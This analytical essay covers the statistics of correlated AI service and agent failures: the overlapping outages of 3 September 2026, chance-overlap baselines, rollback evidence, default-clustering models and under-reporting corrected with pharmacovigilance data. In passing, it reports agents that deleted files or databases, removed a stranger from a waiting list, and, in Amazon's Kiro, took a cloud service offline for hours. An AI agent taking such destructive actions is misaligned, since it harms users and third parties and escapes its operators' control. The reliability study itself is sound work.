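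The remaining explanation is a routing error with no connection to Memphis, which needs no special assumptions because OpenAI makes this kind of mistake quite often. Besides the one on 14 July, incompatible configurations caused outages on 25 July and, according to OpenAI, on 19 August. Some press coverage suggested instead that all three services depended on a failing Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's outage history, and neither Amazon nor Google reported a cloud outage that day.

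| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Memphis outage to Grok | Confirmed by SpaceXAI |
| Memphis outage to other companies renting capacity | Confirmed by SpaceXAI, without names |
| Claude and Grok outages to the coding tool Cursor | Stated by Cursor |
| Routing error to ChatGPT | Stated by OpenAI |
| Memphis outage to Claude | Inferred from the rental deal and the timing |
| Claude and Grok outages to ChatGPT | Speculation |

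Cursor's product runs on other companies' models, and the company attributed its problems that morning to those with Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Counting Cursor as a fourth independent failure would overstate how unusual the morning was.

### How often outages overlap by chance

During the outages, Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but all three services failing at once is unusual. How unusual this is depends on what counts as an outage.

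Suppose one provider has an incident of length d₁ and another has an incident of length d₂ that starts at a random moment in a period T. The two overlap if the second starts at any time from d₂ before the first one's start to d₁ after it. That is a stretch of d₁ + d₂, so the probability of an overlap is (d₁ + d₂)/T. With N₁ and N₂ incidents of those average lengths, the expected number of overlapping pairs is

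N₁ × N₂ × (d₁ + d₂)/T

IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026, averaging 3.7 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, averaging 3.2 hours. January has 744 hours, so chance alone would produce 24 × 14 × (3.7 + 3.2)/744 ≈ 3.1 overlapping pairs on average. Even without a common cause or contagion, at least one overlap that month was more likely than none.

Two long incidents inflate this figure. One at Anthropic lasted over 30 hours, and one at OpenAI, a problem with renewing subscriptions, lasted over 29. Without those two, the expected number is about 1.5. If all the incidents had fallen on weekdays, the same calculation would give 4.4, because they would have been spread over fewer hours.

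The baseline also varies from month to month. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents in OpenAI's public history for July 2026 and 19 for August. With Anthropic's January count and both average lengths unchanged, the formula gives 8.0 overlaps for July's count and 4.2 for August's. OpenAI's incidents also cluster. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) described the 25 July outage as the company's fourth in four days. Clustering at one provider doesn't change the expected number of overlaps if the other provider's timing is unrelated, but it makes the overlaps cluster too.

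Recomputing the baseline from the providers' status histories is therefore better than reusing January's figure. The analyst should use each incident's own start and end times, merge notices about the same event, and leave out incidents that wouldn't stop an agent, such as the subscription problem. The analyst can then shift one provider's entire history by a whole number of weeks and count the overlaps again, which gives a baseline that keeps the weekday pattern and the bunching.

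### Why major outages need their own baseline

On 3 September, large parts of three services failed. Most incidents are small, so using the rate of all incidents greatly overestimates how often such an overlap would happen by chance.

Providers rate severity differently, so their ratings can't be used to define a major outage. In IsDown's January count, five of Anthropic's incidents were major and none of OpenAI's were, so the expected number of overlapping major outages would be zero. IsDown lists ChatGPT's outage of 3 September as minor, although the outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about it, the most for any ChatGPT outage in over a year.

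A rough baseline can use the incidents that OpenAI considered serious enough for a written explanation. There were at least six in July and August 2026, averaging about 2.2 hours. For Anthropic, Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* (2026) records a critical incident of 2 hours 46 minutes on 29 July, and Pulsetic also lists a major one of 3 hours 24 minutes on 24 August. With two incidents at Anthropic and six at OpenAI, the formula gives 0.04 overlaps in two months, or one about every four years. But Anthropic had five major incidents in January alone. If a full count for July and August, which would take an afternoon, found ten, the figure would be 0.2, or one overlap about every nine months.

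For three providers, the expected number of times that all of them are down together is

N₁ × N₂ × N₃ × (d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃)/T²

If Claude, Grok and ChatGPT each have one three-hour major outage a month, at independent times, any given pair overlaps about once in ten years and all three overlap about once in 1,600 years. That rules out three unrelated outages on 3 September, but coincidence could still have played a part. If the Memphis outage took down both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence left to explain is that ChatGPT failed during the same few hours.

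### Coincidences chosen after the fact

The probability of that remaining coincidence is hard to pin down because it depends on which OpenAI incidents count. At least one of Claude and Grok was down for about 3.7 hours. At August's rate of 19 incidents a month, the chance that any OpenAI incident would overlap those hours is about 16 per cent. The chance for a ChatGPT outage of a size that happens only once a year is about one in 1,500. Both calculations are correct, and someone who has already seen the outages can choose either.

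Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) discuss this difficulty in *Methods for Studying Coincidences*. They define a coincidence as a surprising concurrence of events that people perceive as meaningfully related, with no apparent causal connection. Two of their explanations for why coincidences seem so common apply here. First, people accept many possible matches, including near misses, but then calculate the probability of only the one that happened. Second, by what they call the law of truly large numbers, almost any outrageous event will happen to someone if there are enough opportunities.

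Their best-known example is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. Newspapers put the odds at one in 17 trillion, roughly the chance that a particular person who buys two tickets wins with both. But millions of people buy lottery tickets, many of them every week. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that a double winner was more likely than not to appear somewhere in the United States within seven years.

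AI outages also offer many opportunities for coincidence. Eight services make 28 pairs. If each service has one three-hour major outage a month, two outages will overlap by chance about every four months. If people also find it striking when two major outages start within a day of each other, nearly two such pairs will occur by chance each month. A news story about an overlap is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, because reporters write about overlaps and not about the days without them.

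Diaconis and Mosteller include hidden causes among their explanations for coincidences, and a surprising overlap is a sensible reason to start looking for one. The analyst should then state exactly what would count as another match and test for it in later outages, or in evidence other than timing. The scan statistic corrects for searching through many dates, but not for choosing the services or severity after seeing the news.

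### Comparing customers with and without a component

If a shared component caused a burst of failures, customers who use it should have had failures more often than customers who don't. Car accident investigators used the same kind of comparison to trace tyre defects to one plant.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 invented customers had connected their agents to a particular calendar tool, and that 12 of the 14 failures on the worst day occurred among those 50. Agents then failed for 24 per cent of the tool's users and 1.3 per cent of the other 150 customers. If the failures were unrelated to the tool, about 3.5 of the 14 would be expected among its users, and the chance of 12 or more would be about one in a million.

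Chance is then no longer a serious explanation, but something other than the tool may have caused the failures. The tool's users might mostly be in one hosting region, or might all have received the latest model version. The analyst should compare users and non-users within the same region and on the same version. It also helps to compare the two groups' failure rates on ordinary days, because customers who connect many tools may give their agents harder work.

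Incident reports sometimes contain such a comparison implicitly. During the capacity shortage of 30 July, ChatGPT conversations failed but OpenAI's public API did not, which is evidence against any cause that the two share. In an earlier failure of ChatGPT and Codex, a faulty release removed a piece of routing configuration from some clusters of servers, and OpenAI found that services outside those clusters kept working normally. For the September outages, the most useful comparison would be between Claude requests that ran in Memphis and those that ran elsewhere, but only Anthropic can make it.

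Removing a suspected component from the data shows how much of the correlation it explains. *Taxi* includes a laboratory example in which four agents judged the same 2,737 warnings from a code-checking program. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if each had erred independently at its own rate. One software project supplied 265 of the 574. Without that project, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected. The ratio was 4.8 both with and without the project, so the remaining errors were as strongly correlated as before. These correlations are across tasks rather than time, but in field data too, an analyst who has found one real common cause may have missed others.

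### Staggered updates

Comparisons between customers are more convincing when the provider randomly chooses which customers get a component and when. Suppose a provider divides its 200 customers into four groups and updates one group every three days, in random order. If the update causes failures, they should begin in each group soon after that group is updated. A hosting problem or a surge in demand should instead affect all four groups on the same days, whatever version they use.

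The random order also provides a significance test. Four groups can take turns in 24 different orders. If the failures match the actual order better than any of the other 23, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4 per cent. With five groups it could be as low as 1/120. The test requires no assumption about how often agents fail or whether failures come in runs.

If failures spread by contagion, with updated agents sending bad data to other customers' agents, they will also appear in groups that have not yet had the update, mostly among customers who exchange data with the updated ones. That would weaken the comparison between groups, so an analyst who suspects contagion should keep customers who work closely together in the same group.

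Providers rarely choose at random the order in which groups get an update. They often start with their own staff or with small customers, who may use the agent differently. They also rightly stop a release when the first group has trouble, which leaves the analyst with one group instead of four. And the failure may come long after the update, as with the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions.

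Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) shows how an old fault can look like a new one. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change.

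The underlying fault was already more than three weeks old when the change of 29 August made the errors more frequent. Someone who looked only at the dates would have blamed that change, and undoing it would have brought the errors back down to a low level without fixing the fault. The routing also tended to send later requests in a conversation to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

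### Whether a rollback ends the failures

If undoing a change ends the failures, the change probably caused them. This evidence is weaker the more likely the failures were to end anyway. In the status records that Chu and colleagues studied, half of the incidents ended within about 75 minutes. If outages like these are equally likely to end at any moment, one has about a 9 per cent chance of ending by itself in the ten minutes after a rollback. One successful rollback therefore suggests that the change was the cause but doesn't prove it.

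On 25 July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran a much better test. According to OpenAI, a configuration update was incompatible with an internal login service, and some users of ChatGPT, Codex and the API got errors from 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers rolled the update back and the errors stopped. But a bug in the release system let an automatic process reapply the update, and the errors returned from 4:24 until a second rollback ended them at 4:58.

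The failures thus appeared twice with the update and disappeared twice without it. Any other explanation would have to account for all four changes. Few providers would restore a faulty update for all their customers, but they can restore it for a few test accounts or on a copy of the system and get much of the same evidence without harming customers.

A second wave of failures can be a consequence of the first rather than a return of the original cause. This happened two days earlier, when a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers disrupted traffic in one region. Service recovered, but the supplier's automatic protection against hostile traffic then caused another disruption, according to OpenAI. Such contagion is common during recovery. In the cluster failure described above, users' software retried failed requests, which temporarily increased traffic.

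When there is no update to undo, engineers can stop using the suspected component. On 19 July, maintenance by a cloud supplier reduced the capacity of an internal OpenAI service in one region, and OpenAI recovered by sending traffic elsewhere. The recovery shows that the fault was in that region, but not what caused it.

Rollbacks are less informative about the cause of harmful actions than about the cause of outages. Rolling back an agent doesn't restore a deleted database, and a false delivery date already sent to other companies will keep misleading their agents. Analysts should therefore check whether new failures stop after the rollback. If they continue among customers who exchange data with those affected earlier, the cause is now probably contagion rather than the original fault.

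### Matching failure traces

Failures that share a cause often leave similar traces, such as the same error message from the same tool at the same step. In the revoked-credential case from *Taxi*, the same service appeared in every login error. Otherwise, engineers might have investigated each failure separately and worked around it.

*Taxi* presents the case as an anecdote, with no count of the affected runs and no comparison group. An analyst could strengthen it by checking whether runs that didn't use the service avoided the error, and whether the errors stopped once engineers replaced the credential. If the affected runs all belonged to one customer, the case would add nothing to ρ.

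Different traces can share a cause. Similar traces can also mislead, since a vague message such as "service unavailable" has many possible causes. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September. One was the misrouting, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes made the model choose the wrong next word. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of hardware, so the reports did not point to any single cause. An analyst who grouped all complaints about "worse answers" would have mistaken three smaller, overlapping bursts for one large one.

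There is little evidence from 3 September. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions messages that Claude was overloaded, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) mentions missing pages and failed logins at ChatGPT. This is consistent with a loss of capacity at Anthropic and a routing error at OpenAI. But both summaries are machine-written, and losing part of a data centre can overload the rest, so we can't tell from the messages what started Claude's trouble.

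### What corporate defaults add

Companies also tend to go bankrupt in clusters, and economists have long disagreed about the reason. A recession weakens many companies at once, which is a common cause. One company's bankruptcy can also ruin its suppliers and lenders, which is contagion. Researchers can't undo a recession or assign bankruptcies at random, so they have had to infer as much as they can from when bankruptcies happen.

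In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether observed conditions were enough to explain the clusters of US corporate defaults from 1979 to 2004. They estimated each company's probability of default from its debts, the volatility of its assets, its recent share returns, the stock market's recent returns and short-term interest rates. They then added up the probabilities for all companies to get the expected number of defaults at each time.

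They then divided the timeline into periods with equal numbers of expected defaults. For example, three bad months and two quiet years would each form one period if the model predicted eight defaults in each. If the observed conditions explained all the clustering, the number of defaults per period would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of eight. The actual numbers varied more than that, so some clustering remained unexplained.

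The same test would work for agents. A provider could predict each day's failures from usage, model version, region and known hosting faults, and then group the days into periods with, say, five expected failures each. This extends the adjustment for changing use to every condition the provider records. If the counts still have a dispersion index well above 1, the customers share something that isn't in the records, or their failures are causing one another.

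The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can also fail simply because the model of individual risk is poor. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in Corporate Defaults*, applied it to almost the same defaults with different explanatory variables and found no significant remaining clustering. They also pointed out that the test misses contagion that works through the explanatory variables. If one company's bankruptcy lowers another's share price, the model treats the lower price as an outside condition. Similarly, if customers leave a failing agent and overload another, a model that includes usage will count the extra load as ordinary demand.

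Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) went a step further in *Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering*, using about four decades of US defaults. In their model, the rate of defaults at time t is the sum of three parts:

rate(t) = observed conditions + hidden common factor + Σ b × Uₙ × e^(−κ(t − tₙ))

The last part is contagion. Each earlier default n, at time tₙ, raises the rate by b × Uₙ, where U depends on how much debt the company failed to repay. The effect then fades at speed κ. The hidden factor rises and falls independently of defaults. The two can be told apart because contagion makes the rate jump just after a default, and by more after a large one, while a hidden factor should be just as likely to rise before a default as after it. Azizpour and colleagues found that observed and hidden factors together could not explain the clustering, that contagion was a significant source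 of it, and that little remained unexplained once they included all three.

For agents, U could be the number of tasks that a failure pushes onto other customers' systems. If U is 1 for every failure, b is 0.2 extra failures per hour and κ is 0.5 per hour, each failure directly causes an average of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 further failures. Those cause more, so each original failure accounts for an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, failures in total, including itself. A provider could then estimate how many failures it would avoid by stopping the spread, even if it could not remove the original causes.

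A serious difficulty in applying this to agents is that the onset of an agent's failure often isn't public or fairly exact, as default dates are. Suppose a faulty update reaches 30 customers on Monday morning and they notice over the next two days, most of them early. The record will show a jump followed by a gradual decline, which the model would probably classify as contagion. Before fitting such a model, the analyst should check whether the later customers had any contact with the earlier ones through shared data or shared capacity. If they didn't, a hidden common cause is the better explanation.

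### When every customer shares everything

All these comparisons need some variation between customers or over time. Suppose all 200 customers use the same model, instructions, tools and data centre, and the provider changes the model and the main tool on the same night. Fourteen customers' agents fail the next day. Either a faulty model or a faulty tool could explain these failures and when they happened, so timing alone can't show which caused them. Having 20,000 customers wouldn't help if they all received both changes together.

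The provider can still find the cause by undoing one of the two changes and leaving the other in place, or by looking for error messages that name the tool. It can also avoid the problem by making changes on different nights and withholding each one from some randomly chosen customers for a few days.

The group that waits for the update has to be fairly large. If 7 per cent of the updated customers fail and none of ten waiting customers does, that is only weak evidence that the update was to blame. If some other fault had given every customer a 7 per cent chance of failure, all ten waiting customers would still have avoided failure 48 per cent of the time. With 50 waiting customers, that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

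## Correcting for failures that go unreported or are reported in waves

The estimates so far assume that the records contain every failure. In practice, each failure has a *reporting probability*, q, the chance that it appears in the records. If q is the same for every failure, a simple formula gives its effect on the estimates. If q changes over time, independent failures can look correlated. If an editor combines several customers' failures into one entry, correcting for q can't recover the lost information.

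### Failures missed at random

Suppose that each of the 60 failures among the 200 invented customers has a one-in-ten chance of entering the records, whatever happens to the others. On average, six remain. If N customers fail on a given day and Y of those failures enter the records, then

Var(Y) = q²Var(N) + q(1 − q)E(N)

where E(N) is the average of N. Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, use this formula for cases of disease that never reach the health authorities. The first term is the real variation from day to day, which shrinks with the square of q. The second is extra variation, which arises because chance decides which failures enter the records. Dividing by the mean, qE(N), gives

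recorded dispersion index = 1 + q(true index − 1)

With a true index of 4.95 and q = 0.1, the recorded index is 1 + 0.1 × 3.95, or about 1.4.

The correlation shrinks in nearly the same way. A customer's failure now appears with probability qp, and two customers' failures both appear with probability q²P(both fail). Putting these into the definition of ρ gives

recorded ρ = qρ(1 − p)/(1 − qp)

For rare failures this is close to qρ, so 0.020 becomes 0.002.

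The pair ratio stays the same on average because q² multiplies both the observed and the expected number of pairs and cancels out. *A J-function for inhomogeneous point processes* (2010), a paper on the statistics of randomly scattered points, contains a more general result. Deleting points at random leaves their correlation functions unchanged even if the chance of deletion varies by location, as long as the baseline varies with it.

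An unbiased ratio is of little use when there are almost no same-day pairs to count. The 135 same-day pairs shrink by a factor of 100, to about 1.4, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. With six recorded failures, the pair ratio can only be zero or a multiple of 5.6, and about 41 per cent of such records would contain no same-day pairs.

### Why dividing by q fails

The correct procedure is to subtract 1 from the recorded dispersion index, divide the remainder by q and add the 1 back. Dividing each day's count by q instead restores the average of 0.6 failures a day, but it counts each recorded failure as ten failures on the same day. This gives a dispersion index of about 14 instead of 4.95. Even if the customers' failures were independent, the index would be 10, and an analyst would calculate a ρ of about 0.045 when the true value is zero.

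Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, found the same problem in models of contagion. In their model, each case of a disease leads to an average of φ new cases in the next period, and other cases arrive from outside at a steady rate. Missing reports weaken the correlation between one period's count and the next, so the estimate of φ is too low, and dividing the counts by q doesn't correct it. For a true φ of 0.8 and q = 0.4, their formulas give an estimate of 0.52. Each case from outside would then seem to account for about two cases in total instead of five. A provider that fitted such a model to incomplete failure records would similarly underestimate the benefit of stopping failures from spreading.

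Slater and Bebeziqi show that q can be estimated from the counts alone in their simplest model, using the mean, the variance and the correlation between successive periods. This works only because the model fixes how much the true counts vary around their expected value. Bracher and Held allow for additional variation and find that very different values of q then fit the data practically equally well. For agent failures, ρ measures this additional variation, so an analyst can't assume it in order to find q. Bracher and Held recommend taking q from outside evidence and checking how the results change when q varies.

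### Reports that come in waves

A newspaper story about an agent deleting files may prompt customers to report deletions they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose that q is 0.05 on 90 per cent of days and 0.5 on the rest. Its average is 0.095 and the average of its square is 0.02725. If customers fail independently, the expected pair ratio is therefore

0.02725/0.095² = 3.0

even though the true ratio is 1. If the failures really are linked and the waves are unrelated to them, the two effects multiply, and a true ratio of 7.5 would appear as about 23.

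With 200 customers, the records would contain only about six failures, too few to estimate the ratio precisely. As with the weekday pattern, the false clustering is easier to notice with more customers. With 20,000, the dispersion index would be about 12.5, even though the customers shared only the news.

If the analyst knew q for each day, they could include it in the baseline, as with weekday use. Since q is usually unknown, the analyst needs other checks, and the easiest is to sort failures by onset date instead of reporting date. If 12 customers read a story on Monday and that day report deletions from the past two months, their reports form 66 same-day pairs, but the onset dates are scattered. Sorting by onset date doesn't help if the story makes customers more likely to report new failures. Onset dates can also cluster in the days just before a story, because people remember recent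 failures better.

An unrelated type of failure can serve as a control for changes in reporting. For unwanted deletions, this might be badly formatted spreadsheets, if nothing is likely to cause both. If the spreadsheet complaints have a pair ratio of 3 and the deletions have one of 7.5, changes in reporting could explain a factor of 3, leaving about 2.5. This assumes that publicity affects reports of both types equally. A story about deletions will probably prompt more reports of deletions than of bad spreadsheets, so the control is likely to correct too little.

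The analyst can also leave out reports made after the publicity began. In the example, suppose that 4 of the 14 customers that failed on the worst day complained before a story appeared and the other ten complained afterwards. Without those ten, the data have 50 failures and 50 same-day pairs, against 12.4 expected, and the pair ratio falls from 7.5 to 4.0. This test is strict, because some of the ten may have complained late only because they took several days to notice the damage, so it is best to publish both ratios. If clustering disappears when the later reports are left out, the case for a common cause depends on those reports and needs support from the logs.

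### What publicity did to drug reports

Drug regulators have long depended on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which sometimes arrive in very large waves. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to another manufacturer's version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of suspected side effects after the switch. There were 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month during newspaper coverage in early 2018 and about 79 a month while a television channel ran four stories later that year. After each period of coverage, reports fell to a level not significantly different from the original one. The patients had all been taking the drug for months, so it is unlikely to have become more harmful each time the news covered it.

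Their study also tracked control symptoms, which the television stories didn't mention. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories did mention, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Among the controls, dizziness rose from 0.2 to 7, irritability from 0.2 to 4.75 and drug withdrawal syndrome from 0.4 to 4.25. Most of the increases in the controls were not statistically significant, but the test had little power because the starting rates were so low (0.2 a month is one report in five months). The pattern suggests that publicity raised reporting in general, and most for the symptoms in the news.

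MacKrill and colleagues attribute the wave to the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. Many of the symptoms would then be real, but we can't tell from the reports alone which were new and which patients already had but had not bothered to report. With AI agents, only the users have expectations about failures. After reading about deletions, they may check their files more often and blame the agent for a document that a colleague moved.

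A wave of reports is harder to interpret when the product changes at the same time. In 2017 the makers of the French thyroid drug Levothyrox replaced one inactive ingredient with two others, and the new formula received heavy media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42 per cent of all those collected in France, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Researchers in Nice found no pharmacological explanation. An agent update that makes the news would be just as hard to interpret, and only a comparison with customers who had not yet received the update could show whether it caused more failures or just more reports.

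*Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* describes a similar case with two weight-loss and diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. Reports of hair loss jumped around the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) flagged the problem in 2023, and the study could not rule out an effect of media attention.

Official warnings, however, often have no visible effect on the number of reports. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, examined 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued alerts. For 43 of the drugs, they could also test a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. From the two quarters before an alert to the two quarters after, reports rose by at least 1 per cent for 21 drugs with the real alert and for 25 with the sham. They rose by at least 50 per cent for seven drugs in each case.

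This result calls for some caution. Reports on a young drug tend to grow anyway, and the sham alerts came earlier in each drug's life, so ordinary growth could have hidden an effect of the real alerts. Short waves are also hard to detect in long periods, since a week of tenfold reporting would raise a two-quarter total by only about 35 per cent. Four of the five authors worked at AdverseEvents, Inc., which may have had a commercial interest in the reliability of the FDA's database. But other studies had similar results. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* found more reports after an alert for 11 drugs and fewer or no more for 20. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) looked at 11 substances that regulators in Europe had placed on a public list for closer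 monitoring, and found a gradual rise in reports but no immediate jump.

The largest waves followed stories about individual patients, and routine notices mostly did not cause any. For agents, a widely shared account of a lost database is more likely to start a wave than a notice on a status page. An analyst should note the dates of such accounts before looking at the failure data, because almost any burst will have some news story close to it in time.

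### Reports that an editor merges

If a catalogue keeps only one record for each day with any failures, the 60 failures in the example become 30 records. No day has more than one record, so there are no same-day pairs and the pair ratio is zero. The dispersion index is 0.71, below the range that chance would normally produce, as though a failure at one customer made failures at the others less likely.

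Merging only the failures that share a cause makes more sense for a catalogue, but it makes the correlation even harder to notice. Each of the three bursts becomes one record, and the other 33 failures stay separate. The 36 records have a dispersion index of 0.98 and six same-day pairs, compared with 6.4 expected by chance, so the failures look independent, as they did in the earlier example of 1,000 customers.

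Missing reports and merging can also occur together. If q is 0.1, a failure at a single customer has a 10 per cent chance of entering the catalogue. The burst of 14 has a 77 per cent chance, because one report from any of the 14 customers is enough. The expected number of records is then about five, and 35 per cent of them concern common-cause events, compared with 8 per cent of actual events. Someone reading the incident descriptions in such a catalogue would therefore think common causes are more typical than they are.

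### Estimating what is missing from two catalogues

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many in a second catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it needs only two lists and their overlap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two public catalogues. AIAAIC had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and six appeared in both. The AI Incident Database thus contained 6 of AIAAIC's 20, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all such incidents, the total is 16/0.3, or about 53:

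estimated total = n₁ × n₂/m = 20 × 16/6 = 53

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The two catalogues together contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. One match fewer would give 64 and one more would give 46, and a rough 95 per cent range runs from 30, the number already found, to about 70.

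Wang and colleagues also ran a wider search that produced 979 records. They found only 29 duplicates and kept 641 records from AIAAIC and 309 from the AI Incident Database. The same formula gives a total of more than 7,000 incidents for this search, which implies that the catalogues have found only about 13 per cent of incidents, compared with over half on the first estimate. Wang and colleagues calculated neither total, as their aim was to classify failures.

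The total from the wider search is probably too high, because the team did not search the two catalogues in equivalent ways. One route started from a list of 98 agent products compiled from a field in AIAAIC. Other routes used the label "agentic" and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. An incident in both catalogues could easily turn up in only one of the searches, and the formula would then count it as absent from the other catalogue. The team checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. Comparing titles and descriptions may also have missed some duplicates. Of the 950 remaining records, 255 failed the later screening, so the figure of 7,000 is not an estimate of genuine agent failures.

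Other errors push the estimate down. Both catalogues rely on press reports, so they tend to include the same incidents that make the news and miss the same ones that don't. Suppose there are 20 prominent incidents and 80 obscure ones, and each catalogue includes 80 per cent of the prominent incidents and 5 per cent of the obscure ones. Each then lists 20 incidents, with 13 in common on average, and the formula gives a total of 31 instead of 100. Since nobody knows the size of the errors in either direction, the true number could lie outside the range of 53 to 7,000. Kumar and colleagues warn that the number of events nobody ever disclosed or found can't be estimated from duplicates.

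The method is more promising when a provider applies it to its own records. If automatic monitors detect 30 failures, customers report 12 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 and the estimated probability that customers report a failure is 6/30, or 0.2. Monitors and customers don't both rely on news coverage to find failures, but both are more likely to catch a crash than a subtly wrong answer, so the provider should make a separate estimate for each type of failure.

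A direct audit makes fewer assumptions but takes more work. The provider picks customer-days at random, searches their logs for failures and checks how many of these were already in its records. With a failure probability of 0.003, it would need to examine 10,000 customer-days to find about 30 failures. If three of the 30 were already in the records, the estimate of q would be 0.1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.27.

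### How much goes unreported in medicine

Drug researchers have done many such audits by monitoring patients closely and comparing their findings with the official reports. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median q is therefore 0.06, and the middle half ranges from 0.02 to 0.18.

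Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In five general-practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95 per cent overall and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

Even for life-threatening reactions, q varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a disease that destroys the skin, reached the national reporting programme. In an Australian hospital, doctors reported 71.6 per cent of 81 severe skin reactions. Among 80 patients with severe allergic reactions to drugs other than antibiotics and similar medicines, 47.5 per cent had their reactions reported.

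None of these numbers is an estimate for agents. Software can record its own crashes, so q for outages may be close to 1 in a provider's logs. For harmful actions that only a person can recognise, the medical figures are a reason to include values of q well below 0.2 in the analysis. They also show that even severe events can go unreported.

### Who has reason to stay silent

A company whose agent deletes a client's records may have to explain why it gave the agent that permission, and a public report could bring a lawsuit or a higher insurance premium. An employee who wrote a careless instruction has even more reason to restore the backup and say nothing. Providers have a reputation to protect, and some of their contracts may forbid them from discussing a customer's data. A legal duty to report doesn't always overcome these motives. Honda, for example, left many injury and death claims out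 of its mandatory reports to the US road-safety regulator.

But people often fail to report problems even when they have nothing to hide. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had linked underreporting strongly to doctors' knowledge and attitudes. Similarly, an agent's user may not know where to report a failure, or may think that one wrong answer isn't worth reporting.

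Some people can't report an agent failure because they don't know an agent was involved. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reportedly removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and a case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours for people who had never dealt with the agent. They add that failures caught inside an organisation rarely reach public catalogues, so the catalogues may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible, so a careful vendor can look worse than a secretive one.

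These motives make the correlation hard to estimate mainly because they depend on how many customers fail. A customer may blame its own instructions and keep quiet if it fails alone, but complain if it sees others complaining. If all 27 failures in the three bursts enter the records but only a tenth of the other 33 do, the pair ratio rises from 7.5 to about 28 and ρ doubles to about 0.04. ρ can also come out too low, because a whole burst is missing from the records if a fault disables the monitoring system along with the agents, or if the provider keeps its worst day secret.

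### A range instead of a corrected figure

Suppose now that the 60 failures in the example are only those that entered the records. How many customers actually failed, and how strongly their failures are correlated, then depends on q:

| Average q | Actual failures | Customers failing on the worst day, if q is constant | ρ if q is constant | ρ if reporting waves tripled the pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
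| 1 | 60 | 14 | 0.02 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 120 | 28 | 0.04 | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 300 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 140 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 857 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

In the fourth column, ρ is roughly 0.02/q because the pair ratio stays at 7.5 while the true failure rate rises as q falls. In the last column, changes in reporting account for a factor of three, and the true pair ratio is 2.5. The first two rows have no value in that column because reporting waves can't multiply the pair ratio by more than 1 divided by the average q. With an average q of 0.5, they could at most double it.

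The table stops at q = 0.07 because, at that rate, the 14 failures recorded on the worst day imply that all 200 customers failed. At q = 0.05 they would imply 280 failing customers, more than the 200 that exist, although if all 200 had failed, chance would still produce 14 or more reports about 13 per cent of the time. At q = 0.02, the lower quartile of Hazell and Shakir's studies, that many reports would be practically impossible. A large burst in the records therefore sets a lower limit on q for that day.

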